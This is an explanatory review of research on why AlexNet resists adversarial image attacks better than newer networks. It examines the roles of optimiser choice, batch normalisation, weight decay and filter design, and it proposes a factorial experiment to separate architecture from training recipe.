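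VGG, one of AlexNet's nearest relatives, did not keep its advantage under the ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training. This counts against the idea that AlexNet's robustness came from a general ability of its architecture to resist attacks. It does not count against a weaker claim, that ordinary training happens to leave old designs with smaller gradients or larger margins and adversarial training gives newer designs the same benefits.

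None of these experiments include AlexNet. SqueezeNet, which is about as accurate as AlexNet after ordinary training, could have been a partial substitute, but its training collapsed under Peng and colleagues' fast recipe, leaving it at 0.1% accuracy, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories. AlexNet's accuracy under attack would be limited anyway by its low accuracy on unaltered images. With ordinary training it classifies 56.5% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, and adversarial training usually lowers that figure. The best ConvNeXt-B scores 56.3% on images altered by AutoAttack.

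## Experiments that change one component or training choice in the same network

A researcher can keep one architecture and change a single thing about it, such as the optimiser or one type of layer. If the changed network is easier to fool, the cause is either that change or chance. The two changes that matter most for AlexNet are adding batch normalisation and replacing SGD with an adaptive optimiser. Krizhevsky and colleagues used neither, but many of AlexNet's successors have batch normalisation and some were trained with an adaptive optimiser.

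### SGD and adaptive optimisers

SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam and RMSProp divide each step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight with tiny gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) compared the three optimisers on seven image datasets, training every network three times. For the five photograph datasets, they trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs without weight decay and with mirroring as the only augmentation. They chose each learning rate by accuracy on clean validation images, then attacked the networks with the methods of Croce and Hein, who designed AutoAttack.

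They first removed batch normalisation from the ResNet-18, then repeated the experiment with it. The table gives the average results on CIFAR-10.

| Optimiser | Batch normalisation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 1/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | No | 90.16% | 53.93% | 21.27% |
| Adam | No | 90.73% | 50.57% | 13.93% |
| RMSProp | No | 90.46% | 47.87% | 14.03% |
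| SGD | Yes | 92.24% | 48.64% | 9.14% |
| Adam | Yes | 93.38% | 37.70% | 3.80% |
| RMSProp | Yes | 93.57% | 37.70% | 3.76% |

At 2/255, SGD scores about 7 points higher than the adaptive optimisers without batch normalisation and 5 points higher with it. Batch normalisation lowers the score by 12 points with SGD and 10 with the others, so it matters somewhat more than the optimiser. At 1/255, SGD's advantage is larger with batch normalisation (11 points) than without it (3 to 6 points).

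The most robust combination is SGD without batch normalisation, which AlexNet used. The least robust is an adaptive optimiser with batch normalisation, which MobileNet, NASNet and the later Inceptions used. In tests on two otherwise identical ResNet-18 networks at a perturbation size of 2/255, the network with the first combination still correctly classifies 24% of the images it got right before the attack, compared with 4% for the network with the second.

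Without batch normalisation, SGD also came first on the other six datasets at the middle of the three ℓ∞ attack strengths. Its lead over the better adaptive optimiser ranged from 2 points on CIFAR-100 and SVHN to 19 on MNIST. It usually led under random noise too. On Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten categories, medium noise left the SGD network with 67% accuracy and the other two with 28% to 29%. Random noise makes no use of gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain that difference. (The Imagenette results at 2/255 are identical with and without batch normalisation, which is probably a copying error.)

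AlexNet's training also used momentum, which the main experiment left out. When Ma and colleagues added it at AlexNet's value of 0.9, accuracy at 2/255 changed by one point on CIFAR-10 and by at most four points on four other datasets, sometimes up and sometimes down. The advantage of SGD should therefore extend to the version used to train AlexNet, unless weight decay changes the result.

In the Stevens study of traffic signs, AlexNet trained with SGD led the Adam-trained EfficientNet by 40 points at an ε of 0.01, or 2.55/255, and led the Adam-trained VGG-style network by 16. A 7-point optimiser effect is less than a fifth of the larger gap and almost half of the smaller one. This comparison is rough because the students used FGSM and different images, and because most accuracies are already below 25%, which leaves little room for a difference. The 19-point lead on MNIST suggests that the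 optimiser could account for AlexNet's whole lead over the VGG-style network. It seems less likely to account for the 40-point lead over EfficientNet, since even Adam and batch normalisation together lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by only 17 points at 2/255.

Pretraining may have mattered more for the EfficientNet. Ma and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its final classification layers on Imagenette. At 1/255, the transformer scored 1.3% with SGD, 0.7% with Adam and 0.8% with RMSProp, while the ResNet-18 trained from scratch with SGD scored 47%. When nearly all of a network's weights come from earlier training, the optimiser used for the last stage can change very little.

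### A second comparison with less consistent results

*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2020) compared five optimisers on MNIST, with a small convolutional network, and on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18. The attacks were PGD with several step sizes and restarts, plus a gradient-free attack. Each score here is a network's average robust accuracy after ordinary training, taken over all perturbation sizes from zero to a maximum, so 1 is perfect.

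| Optimiser | MNIST, ℓ∞ | MNIST, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Adam | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| RMSProp | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Adagrad (adaptive) | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

Among networks trained without adversarial examples, SGD, with or without momentum, produced the most robust network in two of the four tests, and an adaptive optimiser did so in the other two. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ attack, the kind most relevant to FGSM, SGD with momentum ranked first and plain SGD ranked last. Khoury concluded that non-adaptive methods consistently produce more robust networks, but that conclusion depends heavily on the adversarially trained networks, where one of the two forms of SGD came first or tied for first in all four tests.

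Ma's group picked the learning rates that gave the best clean accuracy, whereas Khoury picked the optimiser settings that gave the most robust network on validation images. Adaptive optimisers may match SGD when tuned for robustness, in which case part of the gap in Ma's study comes from choosing learning rates for accuracy. Ma's study is the better model for AlexNet and its successors, since their designers wanted accuracy. Each of Khoury's scores comes from a single trained network, so chance could also explain why momentum seemed to matter so much in that study and so little in Ma's.

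### Why an adaptive optimiser might make a network fragile

Khoury also analysed a linear classification task, taken from earlier work on generalisation, on which adaptive optimisers do far worse. Labels are +1 or −1. The first feature of each example equals its label, and the second and third are always 1. Each example also has its own block of five features, which are zero in all other examples. The block contains a single 1 if the example is positive and five 1s if it is negative.

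Suppose there are 60 positive and 40 negative training examples. With three shared features, one more for each positive example and five more for each negative example, the training set contains 3 + 60 + 5 × 40 = 263 features. An adaptive optimiser that starts from zero gives them all weights of equal size, however often they occurred. The weights are positive for the shared features and the positive examples' own features, and negative for the negative examples' own features. If each weight has size 1, a new positive example scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 from the shared features, because its own features never appeared in training and have no weight. An attacker who changes every feature by δ can lower the score by 263δ, so the classifier tolerates a change of only 3/263, or about 0.011, per feature.

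SGD finds the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. It gives the first feature a weight of 0.97, the other two shared features 0.013 each, and every private feature a weight of about 0.01 in absolute value. The absolute values of all the weights add up to 3.86. A new positive example scores 0.99 and a new negative one −0.94, so the solution tolerates changes of up to 0.99/3.86 = 0.26 and 0.94/3.86 = 0.24, respectively. With ten times as much training data, the adaptive solution would tolerate a change of only 0.001, while the SGD solution would still tolerate about 0.25. A classifier that used only the first feature would tolerate more than either, withstanding any change smaller than 1.

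The example exaggerates the problem because the adaptive solution labels everything positive, including a new negative example, which scores −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. Real networks trained with Adam are about as accurate as those trained with SGD, so an explanation of their fragility has to be consistent with that accuracy.

Any image is a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness across the whole picture to rapid pixel-by-pixel alternation. Ma and colleagues removed more than half of these waves from the training images, choosing either the fastest or the weakest, and networks trained on the result were still nearly as accurate on unaltered test images. Their explanation is that training puts little restriction on how a network responds to waves it does not need for accurate classification, so an attacker can exploit its response to them.

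One experiment split image frequencies into ten bands, from low to high, and added random noise to one band at a time. Noise in the lowest band hurt the networks about equally, regardless of optimiser. Noise in the higher bands did much more harm to networks trained with Adam or RMSProp.

A linear model with three inputs shows how the optimiser can matter. If Adam uses only the current gradient, it reduces to sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss. The highest-frequency pattern over three pixels is (1, −2, 1). Suppose the training images contain no component of this pattern. Then the gradients don't either. For example, the gradient (3, 1, −1) has none because 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. Ordinary gradient descent therefore never changes the model's response to the pattern. But the signs of that gradient are (1, 1, −1), and 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, so sign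 descent does change the response. Later training cannot reliably undo this change, because the response to the pattern doesn't affect the training loss.

For a linear model that fits the data perfectly, the average loss under the worst ℓ2 attack is ε²/2 times the sum of the squared weights, so any weight on an unused wave increases it. In the group's simulation, sign descent raised this worst-case loss by only about 15% over gradient descent, but the model had a single unused wave, while photographs have thousands.

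For deep networks, multiplying the largest possible amplification in each layer gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Networks trained with SGD had the lowest estimated bound on all seven datasets, but differences in the bound poorly predicted differences in robustness. On CIFAR-10, the RMSProp network's bound was nearly a third higher than the Adam network's, yet their average accuracy under noise and attacks differed by about one point. On CIFAR-100, the three bounds were within 4% of each other, yet the SGD network's average accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher than that of the other two. The evidence about frequencies is more convincing because it comes from direct tests of the trained networks.

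Deep networks still varied in robustness with the choice of optimiser after adversarial training, which should reduce the optimiser's influence. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attacks of size 8/255 was 45% with SGD and momentum and 34% with RMSProp. Khoury proved that in linear regression with ℓ2 attacks, adversarial training has a single best solution for almost every attack size, so any sound optimiser reaches it.

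### Batch normalisation

VGG is a good network for testing batch normalisation because it predates that layer and works without it. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained VGGs with and without the layer as part of a study on five datasets. For photographs of house numbers, they used five random seeds and the same SGD recipe for both versions of an eight-layer VGG. Adding batch normalisation raised clean accuracy from 92.6% to 94.5% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 27% to 10%.

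The CIFAR-10 experiments also varied the depth. The PGD attack used an ε of 0.03 on normalised pixels, which is about 2/255 on the original images.

| Layers | Clean, without batch normalisation | Clean, with | PGD, without | PGD, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.3% | 90.5% | 55.6% | 40.6% |
| 11 | 90.4% | 91.2% | 53.7% | 43.8% |
| 13 | 91.7% | 93.0% | 40.3% | 28.5% |
| 16 | Did not train | 92.8% | Did not train | 28.9% |
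| 19 | Did not train | 92.7% | Did not train | 30.0% |

Batch normalisation lowers robustness by 10 to 15 points at each depth where the network trained successfully both with and without it. Ma's group later found a similar drop of 10 to 12 points with a ResNet-18. The networks with batch normalisation had a higher learning rate here, but that does not explain the drop, because the eight-layer network still lost 17 points in a separate test with equal rates.

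The same table gives some support to the idea that having few layers makes AlexNet more robust. Without batch normalisation, the eight-layer VGG is 15 points more robust than the 13-layer one, although it is slightly less accurate on clean images. But this trend did not hold on ImageNet, where VGG-19 was more robust than VGG-13.

For ImageNet, Galloway and colleagues attacked networks with PyTorch's published weights, using 20 steps of PGD with an ε of 0.01 on normalised pixels, or roughly 0.6 brightness levels out of 255. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's top five predictions. These are seven of the eleven networks they tested, with retained accuracies calculated from their figures.

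| Network | Batch normalisation | Clean, top five | PGD, top five | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | 79.1% | 39.1% | 49% |
| VGG-11 | No | 88.6% | 37.1% | 42% |
| VGG-11 | Yes | 89.8% | 26.1% | 29% |
| VGG-16 | No | 90.4% | 32.8% | 36% |
| VGG-16 | Yes | 91.5% | 22.0% | 24% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 88.7% | 31.1% | 35% |
| DenseNet-121 | Yes | 92.0% | 34.8% | 38% |

AlexNet is the least accurate of the eleven networks on clean images and the most accurate under attack, so it ranks first by both robust and retained accuracy. This supports Su and colleagues' survey with a different kind of attack. The survey's main results came from targeted attacks, whereas PGD here only had to cause a wrong answer. But counting the top five guesses makes the test more lenient, because an attack designed to raise the loss may still leave the right category in second or third place.

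AlexNet's robust accuracy is 13 points higher than that of VGG-11 with batch normalisation, but only 2 points higher than that of VGG-11 without it. Batch normalisation could therefore account for most of AlexNet's lead over the first of these networks. It could also account for 11 points of AlexNet's 17-point lead over VGG-16 with batch normalisation. Other factors must also matter, because DenseNet-121 has batch normalisation and still did better than three of the four VGGs without it.

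Juraev and colleagues found an effect of only 0.6 points under PGD for similar pairs of VGGs, probably because PGD is a stronger attack and left little room for a difference. But the effect here was also small, at 2 to 4 points, when only the networks' first guesses were counted.

Gradient masking could make a comparison based on FGSM miss the effect or even reverse it, as happened with Lee and Chandrakasan's small network. To check whether masking affected their results, Galloway and colleagues took VGG-11 networks with and without batch normalisation and attacked each kind with images made using the other's gradients. The network with batch normalisation classified 42% of these images correctly, and the one without it classified 59%. This is consistent with a real difference in robustness, but it could also be because attacks made with a batch-normalised network transfer less well.

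### Two explanations for the effect of batch normalisation

Galloway and colleagues argue that batch normalization discards information about how far apart images are. It gives each unit's activations the same average and spread in every batch, so a clear image and an ambiguous one can end up closer together than they should. They also argue that stacking these layers amplifies small differences in the input.

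Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, instead attribute the vulnerability to the averages that the normalization layer stores during training and uses at test time. These averages come from clean images, and an attack shifts the activations away from them. Replacing the stored averages with those of the test batch raised a ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD from 23.1% to 46.6%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%. On ImageNet, the same change raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 4.4% to 19.0% without reducing its clean accuracy.

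These gains are large, but they don't prove that the stored averages are the cause. If the attack was designed for a network that used the stored averages, changing them afterwards would weaken the attack even if they were not the cause. The remedy also needs a batch of attacked images at once, so it would not help a network that receives one image at a time.

The same experiments also compare an older design, VGG-16, with a newer one, ResNet-50. With batch normalisation and the usual stored averages, both had a clean accuracy of about 93.6% on CIFAR-10. Under PGD, accuracy fell to 53.7% for the VGG-16 and 29.1% for the ResNet-50. Neither batch normalisation nor clean accuracy can explain this gap, because both networks used batch normalisation and had almost the same clean accuracy. Awais and colleagues suggest that VGG's larger number of weights may be responsible.

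### Weight decay and the effect of image size

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that larger images make trained networks easier to fool. Galloway and colleagues dispute that this is inevitable. They enlarged MNIST digits and trained a small fully connected network on them without batch normalisation. Its accuracy under an iterative attack fell from 66.7% at 28 pixels per side to 47.6% at 84 pixels. After they added weight decay, tuned for each image size, accuracy under attack was 87.9% at both 56 and 84 pixels, and clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less.

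With weight decay, the version with batch normalisation was also about equally robust at both sizes, although it scored about 22 points lower. Weight decay therefore seems to have removed the effect of image size with or without batch normalisation. Classifying enlarged digits is very easy, and the weight decay needed for photographs may reduce accuracy more. Still, the square-root law may overstate how much of AlexNet's lead over NASNet comes from NASNet's larger images.

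The evidence on optimisers also leaves out the effect of weight decay, because Ma's group switched it off. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet with weight decay, which may narrow or widen the difference between Adam and SGD. It cannot easily explain how AlexNet's results differ from VGG's, since Simonyan and Zisserman used the same amount.

### RobustART's trials of training techniques

Tang and colleagues also switched individual training techniques on or off for several ImageNet networks, keeping the rest of the training setup fixed. Replacing SGD with the adaptive optimiser AdamW made ResNets and RegNets easier to fool in most tests, in line with the results on smaller datasets. It had the opposite effect on networks designed for phones. With AdamW, a MobileNetV3's score under PGD rose from 11.4% to 21.6%, and its clean accuracy rose from 69.2% to 73.6%.

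This result makes the optimiser an unlikely explanation for the weakness of MobileNets, one of the more consistent survey results. Their designers used RMSProp, another adaptive optimiser, and if MobileNetV3 is typical, SGD might have made them even weaker. The result also means that no single correction for the optimiser would make AlexNet comparable with every newer network.

Several other techniques separate AlexNet's training from more recent recipes:

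- Dropout slightly reduced the robustness of convolutional networks in most tests. AlexNet's heavy use of it is therefore unlikely to be what protects it.
- Stronger augmentation lowered the share of images that withstood every attack in most cases. The two methods tested were Mixup, which blends pairs of images, and AugMix, which blends several altered copies of one image. AlexNet's augmentation was much lighter.
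- Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 categories, also lowered that share, for both convolutional networks and transformers.
- Averaging the weights over the course of training raised a RegNet's score from 19.6% to 24.2% under an iterative attack at 0.5/255.
- Label smoothing helped against most attacks. The largest gain was for an MLP-Mixer, from 0.2% to 8.3% under PGD at 2/255.

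The results suggest that, among newer training techniques, augmentation and pretraining can make a network more fragile, while weight averaging and label smoothing can make it less so. The combined effect of these techniques on a particular network is hard to predict because they may interact, as the optimiser and batch normalisation did on CIFAR-10.

The gain from label smoothing is somewhat suspect because smoothing changes how confident a network becomes, which can affect the gradients an attack uses. The MLP-Mixer's gain might shrink under a stronger attack, as the gains from a modern training recipe did in Hesse and colleagues' survey.

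### Smoother filters

If sensitivity to high-frequency patterns makes networks fragile, filters that respond less to them should help. Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, tested this with ConvMixer, a convolutional network that keeps its spatial filters separate from the layers that combine channels. They set the spatial filters to random values, froze them, and trained only the other layers. This alone reduced accuracy only slightly. Also smoothing the random filters before training raised accuracy under the strongest attack by more than a quarter of its previous value, without lowering clean accuracy.

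Freezing the filters also helped without any smoothing. Among ResNets rebuilt with separate spatial filters, those with frozen random filters were harder to fool on CIFAR-10 than those with trained filters. This difference disappeared with adversarial training. The experiments used only FGSM and two-step PGD, so stronger attacks might reduce these gains.

Smoothness cannot be the whole explanation, because the filters that ConvMixer learned in ordinary training were already smooth, responding mainly to low spatial frequencies. Cazenavette and colleagues concluded that something else must make learned filters fragile. One possibility they mention is that such filters pick up statistical shortcuts in the training images.

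### What this implies for AlexNet's own layers

None of these experiments altered AlexNet itself, but some of them narrow down which of its parts could matter. Response normalisation is the easiest to rule out as a requirement, because PyTorch's AlexNet lacks it and was still the most robust of the eleven networks that Galloway and colleagues attacked. The 2012 version, which has that layer, might be more or less robust.

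AlexNet's large first-layer filters remain a possible cause. An 11 by 11 filter can respond to low spatial frequencies and filter out high ones, which a single 3 by 3 filter can do only crudely. In RobustART's supernets, larger filters were associated with greater robustness. But ordinary training doesn't prevent a large filter from learning to detect high frequencies too. One could measure how strongly AlexNet's trained filters respond to each frequency without retraining the network.

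The effect of the stride of four is harder to judge because it may depend on filter size. If a filter responds to high-frequency patterns, moving it four pixels at a time can make them indistinguishable from low-frequency ones in later layers. Smooth filters would prevent this, so changing only the stride or only the filter size could give a misleading answer.

The lack of batch normalisation is the feature of AlexNet's design with the best experimental support as an explanation for its robustness. It could explain much of AlexNet's lead over a ResNet or a batch-normalised VGG, but none of its lead over the original VGGs or the original GoogLeNet, which also lack it. All of those networks were also trained with SGD, so the optimiser cannot explain AlexNet's lead over them either.

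## An experiment that would separate architecture from training recipe

No published study appears to have trained AlexNet and several of its successors with the same set of recipes and then attacked every resulting network. Statisticians call such an experiment a factorial design, because it covers every combination of two or more factors, in this case architecture and recipe. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, describe the underlying problem with a short formula:

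accuracy = f(A, T, N)

A is the architecture, T is the training recipe, and N is the measurement noise. The formula was written for accuracy on clean images, but it applies equally well to robust accuracy. Most comparisons between AlexNet and newer networks change A and T together.

### Why the experiment needs all four combinations

Suppose AlexNet trained with SGD has a robust accuracy of 60% and EfficientNet trained with Adam has 35% (these numbers are invented). The 25-point gap could come from the architecture, the optimiser or both, and attacking more images would not show which. To find out, the researcher also has to train AlexNet with Adam and EfficientNet with SGD.

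| | SGD | Adam | Cost of Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| EfficientNet | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| AlexNet's lead | 10 points | 10 points | |

Adam costs each network 15 points, and AlexNet leads by 10 points with either optimiser. The gap therefore splits into 15 points for the recipe and 10 for the architecture. Three cells would give the same split, but only on the assumption that Adam costs EfficientNet as much as it costs AlexNet. The fourth cell tests that assumption, which fails in this second invented table:

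| | SGD | Adam | Cost of Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| EfficientNet | 57% | 35% | 22 points |
| AlexNet's lead | 3 points | 23 points | |

How the 25 points divide now depends on which factor is changed first. Starting from AlexNet with SGD, a researcher who changes the optimiser first would attribute 2 points to the optimiser and 23 to the architecture. Changing the architecture first would give 3 points to the architecture and 22 to the optimiser. Averaging the two gives 12 points for the optimiser and 13 for the architecture, which wrongly suggests two separate causes of about equal size. Most of the loss comes from the interaction between EfficientNet and Adam, which accounts for 20 points because switching to Adam loses 22 points on EfficientNet but only 2 on AlexNet.

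Wightman and colleagues found that architecture and training recipe interact in their effect on clean accuracy. They tuned one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, then trained both networks with both recipes. ResNet-50 was more accurate with its own recipe, by 79.9% to 79.6%, but DeiT-S was more accurate with the other, by 80.4% to 79.2%. The choice of recipe therefore determined which network was more accurate, and a study that used only one recipe would have missed this.

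Galloway and colleagues measured robust accuracy for two architectures, each with and without batch normalisation. They trained an eight-layer VGG and a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with SGD and attacked them with PGD. The WideResNet without batch normalisation used Fixup, a way of setting the starting weights that makes residual networks trainable without normalisation.

| | Without batch normalisation | With | Cost |
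|---|---|---|---|
| VGG (2014) | 52.9% | 35.7% | 17.2 points |
| WideResNet (2016) | 20.3% | 14.9% | 5.4 points |

The older design is far ahead in both columns, although its clean accuracy is about seven points lower. Batch normalisation seems to hurt VGG three times as much in percentage points, but VGG also started with higher robust accuracy. As a proportion of that starting accuracy, the loss is 33% for VGG and 27% for the WideResNet, so most of the interaction disappears. Researchers should therefore check an apparent interaction on both the absolute and relative scales, especially when some scores are close to zero.

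### Networks, recipes and measurements

A practical version of the experiment could use AlexNet, VGG-11, ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. VGG-11 is a safer choice than the deeper VGGs because the experiment needs it without batch normalisation, and Galloway and colleagues could not train VGGs deeper than 13 layers that way. Each network would go through four recipes:

- the 2012 recipe, with SGD, momentum, light augmentation and a learning rate cut in steps;
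- SGD with current settings, including a smoothly falling learning rate, heavier augmentation, label smoothing and weight averaging;
- the 2012 recipe with Adam in place of SGD and no other change in kind;
- pretraining on other images with the 2012 recipe, followed by fine-tuning.

Comparing the 2012 recipe with its Adam version isolates the effect of the optimiser. The "current settings" recipe changes several things at once, so it can show that newer training matters but not which part of it matters.

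To reduce computation, the experiment could train the networks to classify 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, at 224 by 224 pixels, and use images from the other 900 for pretraining. Using downloaded weights would take less computation, but it would bring back the differences in training recipe that confound surveys of published models.

The attacks should change the raw pixels before any normalisation, with ε at 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 out of 255 for every network. Each cell needs FGSM, because the question is about it, as well as AutoAttack and the usual checks for gradient masking. The experiment should also record minimal distortion, since a single ε may suit some networks badly.

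Wightman and colleagues needed 55 hours on four V100 graphics cards to train a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs on the full ImageNet. At that rate, 100 epochs on a tenth of the categories would take about 7 hours on one card. With five seeds per cell, the 75 runs without pretraining would take about 550 card-hours. Pretraining a separate network for each seed would add about 1,650, and trying 12 settings in each cell would add about 1,400. The total is roughly 3,600 card-hours, or 19 days on eight cards, if the average network takes about as long to train as a ResNet-50. Leaving out the pretrained cells would cut the total by about half.

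### Tuning each cell fairly

Even when every network shares one training recipe, some settings, such as the learning rate, need to be tuned for each network. Ma and colleagues found that the best learning rates on CIFAR-10 were 0.2 for SGD and 0.0002 for Adam. Using either value for both optimisers would have made one of them train badly and the comparison uninformative.

The best training recipe also depends on the architecture. With their original recipes, EfficientNet-B0 reaches 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet and ResNet-50 reaches 76.1%. With the longest of the recipes that Wightman and colleagues developed for ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 reaches 77.0% and ResNet-50 reaches 80.4%.

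The best compromise is probably to fix the optimiser, augmentation and length of training within each recipe, and to tune the learning rate and weight decay separately for each combination of architecture and recipe. Every combination should get the same number of trials, and the researcher should choose the settings by clean accuracy on held-out images. If the settings were chosen by robustness, the experiment would instead measure how robust each combination can be made.

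Training may still fail in some cells. One in ten of Galloway and colleagues' 13-layer VGGs without batch normalisation did no better than guessing, even on the training images. Researchers should define a failed run in advance and report how many there were. They should leave a cell blank if most of its runs fail, because recording a low robust accuracy there would create a false interaction.

AlexNet can benefit from newer training recipes. *FBNetV3* (2020) reports that a recipe found by automatic search for a different network raised AlexNet's ImageNet accuracy from 56.6% to 62.3%. *Augment your batch* (2019) reports a rise from 58.3% to 62.3% when each training batch held several altered copies of every image. These results show that an old network can be trained with a new recipe, but they cover only accuracy on unattacked images.

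### Matching networks on clean accuracy

AlexNet will be less accurate than the newer networks in nearly every cell. Stopping the newer networks' training when they reach AlexNet's accuracy would remove this difference, but a ConvNeXt stopped early differs from a fully trained AlexNet in more than its architecture. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that networks can lose robustness late in training, so the interrupted ConvNeXt might be unusually robust for its accuracy, which would hide a real advantage of AlexNet's.

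Stopping training early also adds noise. At epoch 100 of 300, Wightman and colleagues' ResNet-50s differed by up to 10 points in accuracy depending on the random seed, while the final networks were within half a point of each other. The learning rate is still high in the middle of training, so when a network reaches a given accuracy depends partly on chance. A shorter schedule in which the learning rate still falls to its final value would avoid this.

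A better approach is to save the weights at many points during training and plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy for every cell. If AlexNet's curve lies above ConvNeXt's wherever the two overlap, AlexNet's low clean accuracy does not explain its robustness. The researcher should also report the unmatched results, because part of the architecture's effect may work through clean accuracy, and matching on clean accuracy removes that part along with the confounding.

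### Batch normalisation and dropout

Batch normalisation should be a separate factor, because classing it as either architecture or recipe would decide the answer in advance. AlexNet and VGG-11 can be trained with or without it, and Fixup makes it possible to train ResNet-50 without it. Training these three networks with and without batch normalisation, using both SGD and Adam, gives 12 cells, six of which are already in the main experiment. ConvNeXt uses a different kind of normalisation, and an EfficientNet without any might not train well, so both would keep their original normalisation.

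Dropout is part of the training recipe, so the researcher can apply the same rate before the final layer of every network. AlexNet also has dropout before an earlier fully connected layer, which most newer designs don't have, so it needs one extra training run with that dropout switched off.

### Separating age from the features that changed with it

Five architectures are still a small sample for a claim about age. Chance would put them in exact order from oldest to newest one time in 120, and in roughly that order much more often. Adding a second design from each period would help, particularly if it differed greatly from the first, but running more seeds would not.

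A researcher can also swap one feature at a time between older and newer networks. AlexNet could get a first layer of small filters, a smaller stride, shortcut connections, or average pooling in place of its large fully connected layers. The reverse swaps matter just as much. If AlexNet loses 8 points when it gets ResNet's first layer, and ResNet gains about 8 when it gets AlexNet's, the first layer is a convincing cause. If only one network's score changes, the effect depends on the rest of the design.

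Replacing the fully connected layers also removes most of AlexNet's weights, and size may matter by itself. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that across published models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with about 13% lower attack success. AlexNet has more than 11 times as many weights as EfficientNet-B0. Testing an AlexNet with much narrower fully connected layers would show how much of any change is due to size.

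### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's architecture | AlexNet leads with every recipe | The lead disappears when all networks use the 2012 recipe |
| AlexNet's low accuracy | All networks fall on one curve of robustness against clean accuracy | Equally accurate networks differ clearly in robustness |
| The training recipe | Networks with the same recipe are about equally robust | Large differences remain within each recipe |
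| A faulty test | The lead vanishes under AutoAttack with ε on raw pixels | The lead persists there at several values of ε |

If a current recipe made AlexNet both more accurate and easier to fool, either the recipe or the higher accuracy could be responsible. Training ConvNeXt with the 2012 recipe would help to show which, provided it was still more accurate than AlexNet. ConvNeXt should be about as robust as AlexNet if the recipe is responsible, and easier to fool if accuracy is.

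The explanations can also be partly right. If the lead shrank from 20 points to 8 when all networks used the 2012 recipe, that would be evidence against architecture being the whole cause, but it could still be a contributing one. So estimating the size of each effect, with its margin of error, is more useful than deciding which explanation is right.

### How many seeds each cell needs

The answer depends on how much robust accuracy varies between training runs that differ only in random seed. Clean accuracy varies very little, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points across 100 seeds for Wightman and colleagues' ResNet-50s.

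Robust accuracy varies more between runs. Galloway and colleagues report standard errors for groups of three to five runs, and multiplying these by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard deviation. For their VGGs and WideResNets under PGD, the standard deviation ranges from about 0.2 to 2.2 points. Estimates from so few runs are very uncertain. With three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) used 50 runs per configuration to measure variation in test accuracy. With that many runs, the true standard deviation would probably be within a quarter of the estimate.

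To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two cells, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / d²

seeds per cell, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ at 2.2, a 5-point difference needs about 3 seeds and a 2-point difference needs 19. An interaction needs twice as many as a difference of the same size, because it combines the noise of four cells instead of two. Five seeds per cell could therefore detect differences of about 4 points and interactions of about 5.5, which is enough for effects like those in the invented tables.

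Variation between seeds can be much larger, however. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small ResNets on MNIST and stopped each when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then used a program to try to prove, for each image, that no change within ε could alter the network's answer. At an ε of 0.007, the proof succeeded on 54% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between seeds, even though training had stopped at the same accuracy. With that much variation, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 130 seeds per cell.

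The choice of ε probably exaggerates this variation. The average share of images proved robust fell from 82% at ε = 0.006 to 22% at 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. Two networks could therefore score 30 points apart at 0.007 even if one resists changes only 0.001 larger than the other does. Their minimal distortions would differ by only about a seventh, so it is worth measuring minimal distortion as well as robust accuracy. Le and Cao also counted only the images that a program could prove robust, and an image without a proof may still withstand every attack.

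Adversarial training seems to reduce the variation between runs. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.15 points under PGD over five runs of a ResNet-18. The attack adds little noise, since repeating AutoAttack with four seeds barely changed the results in *RobustBench* (2020). The experiment should therefore train more networks rather than repeat attacks on the same ones.

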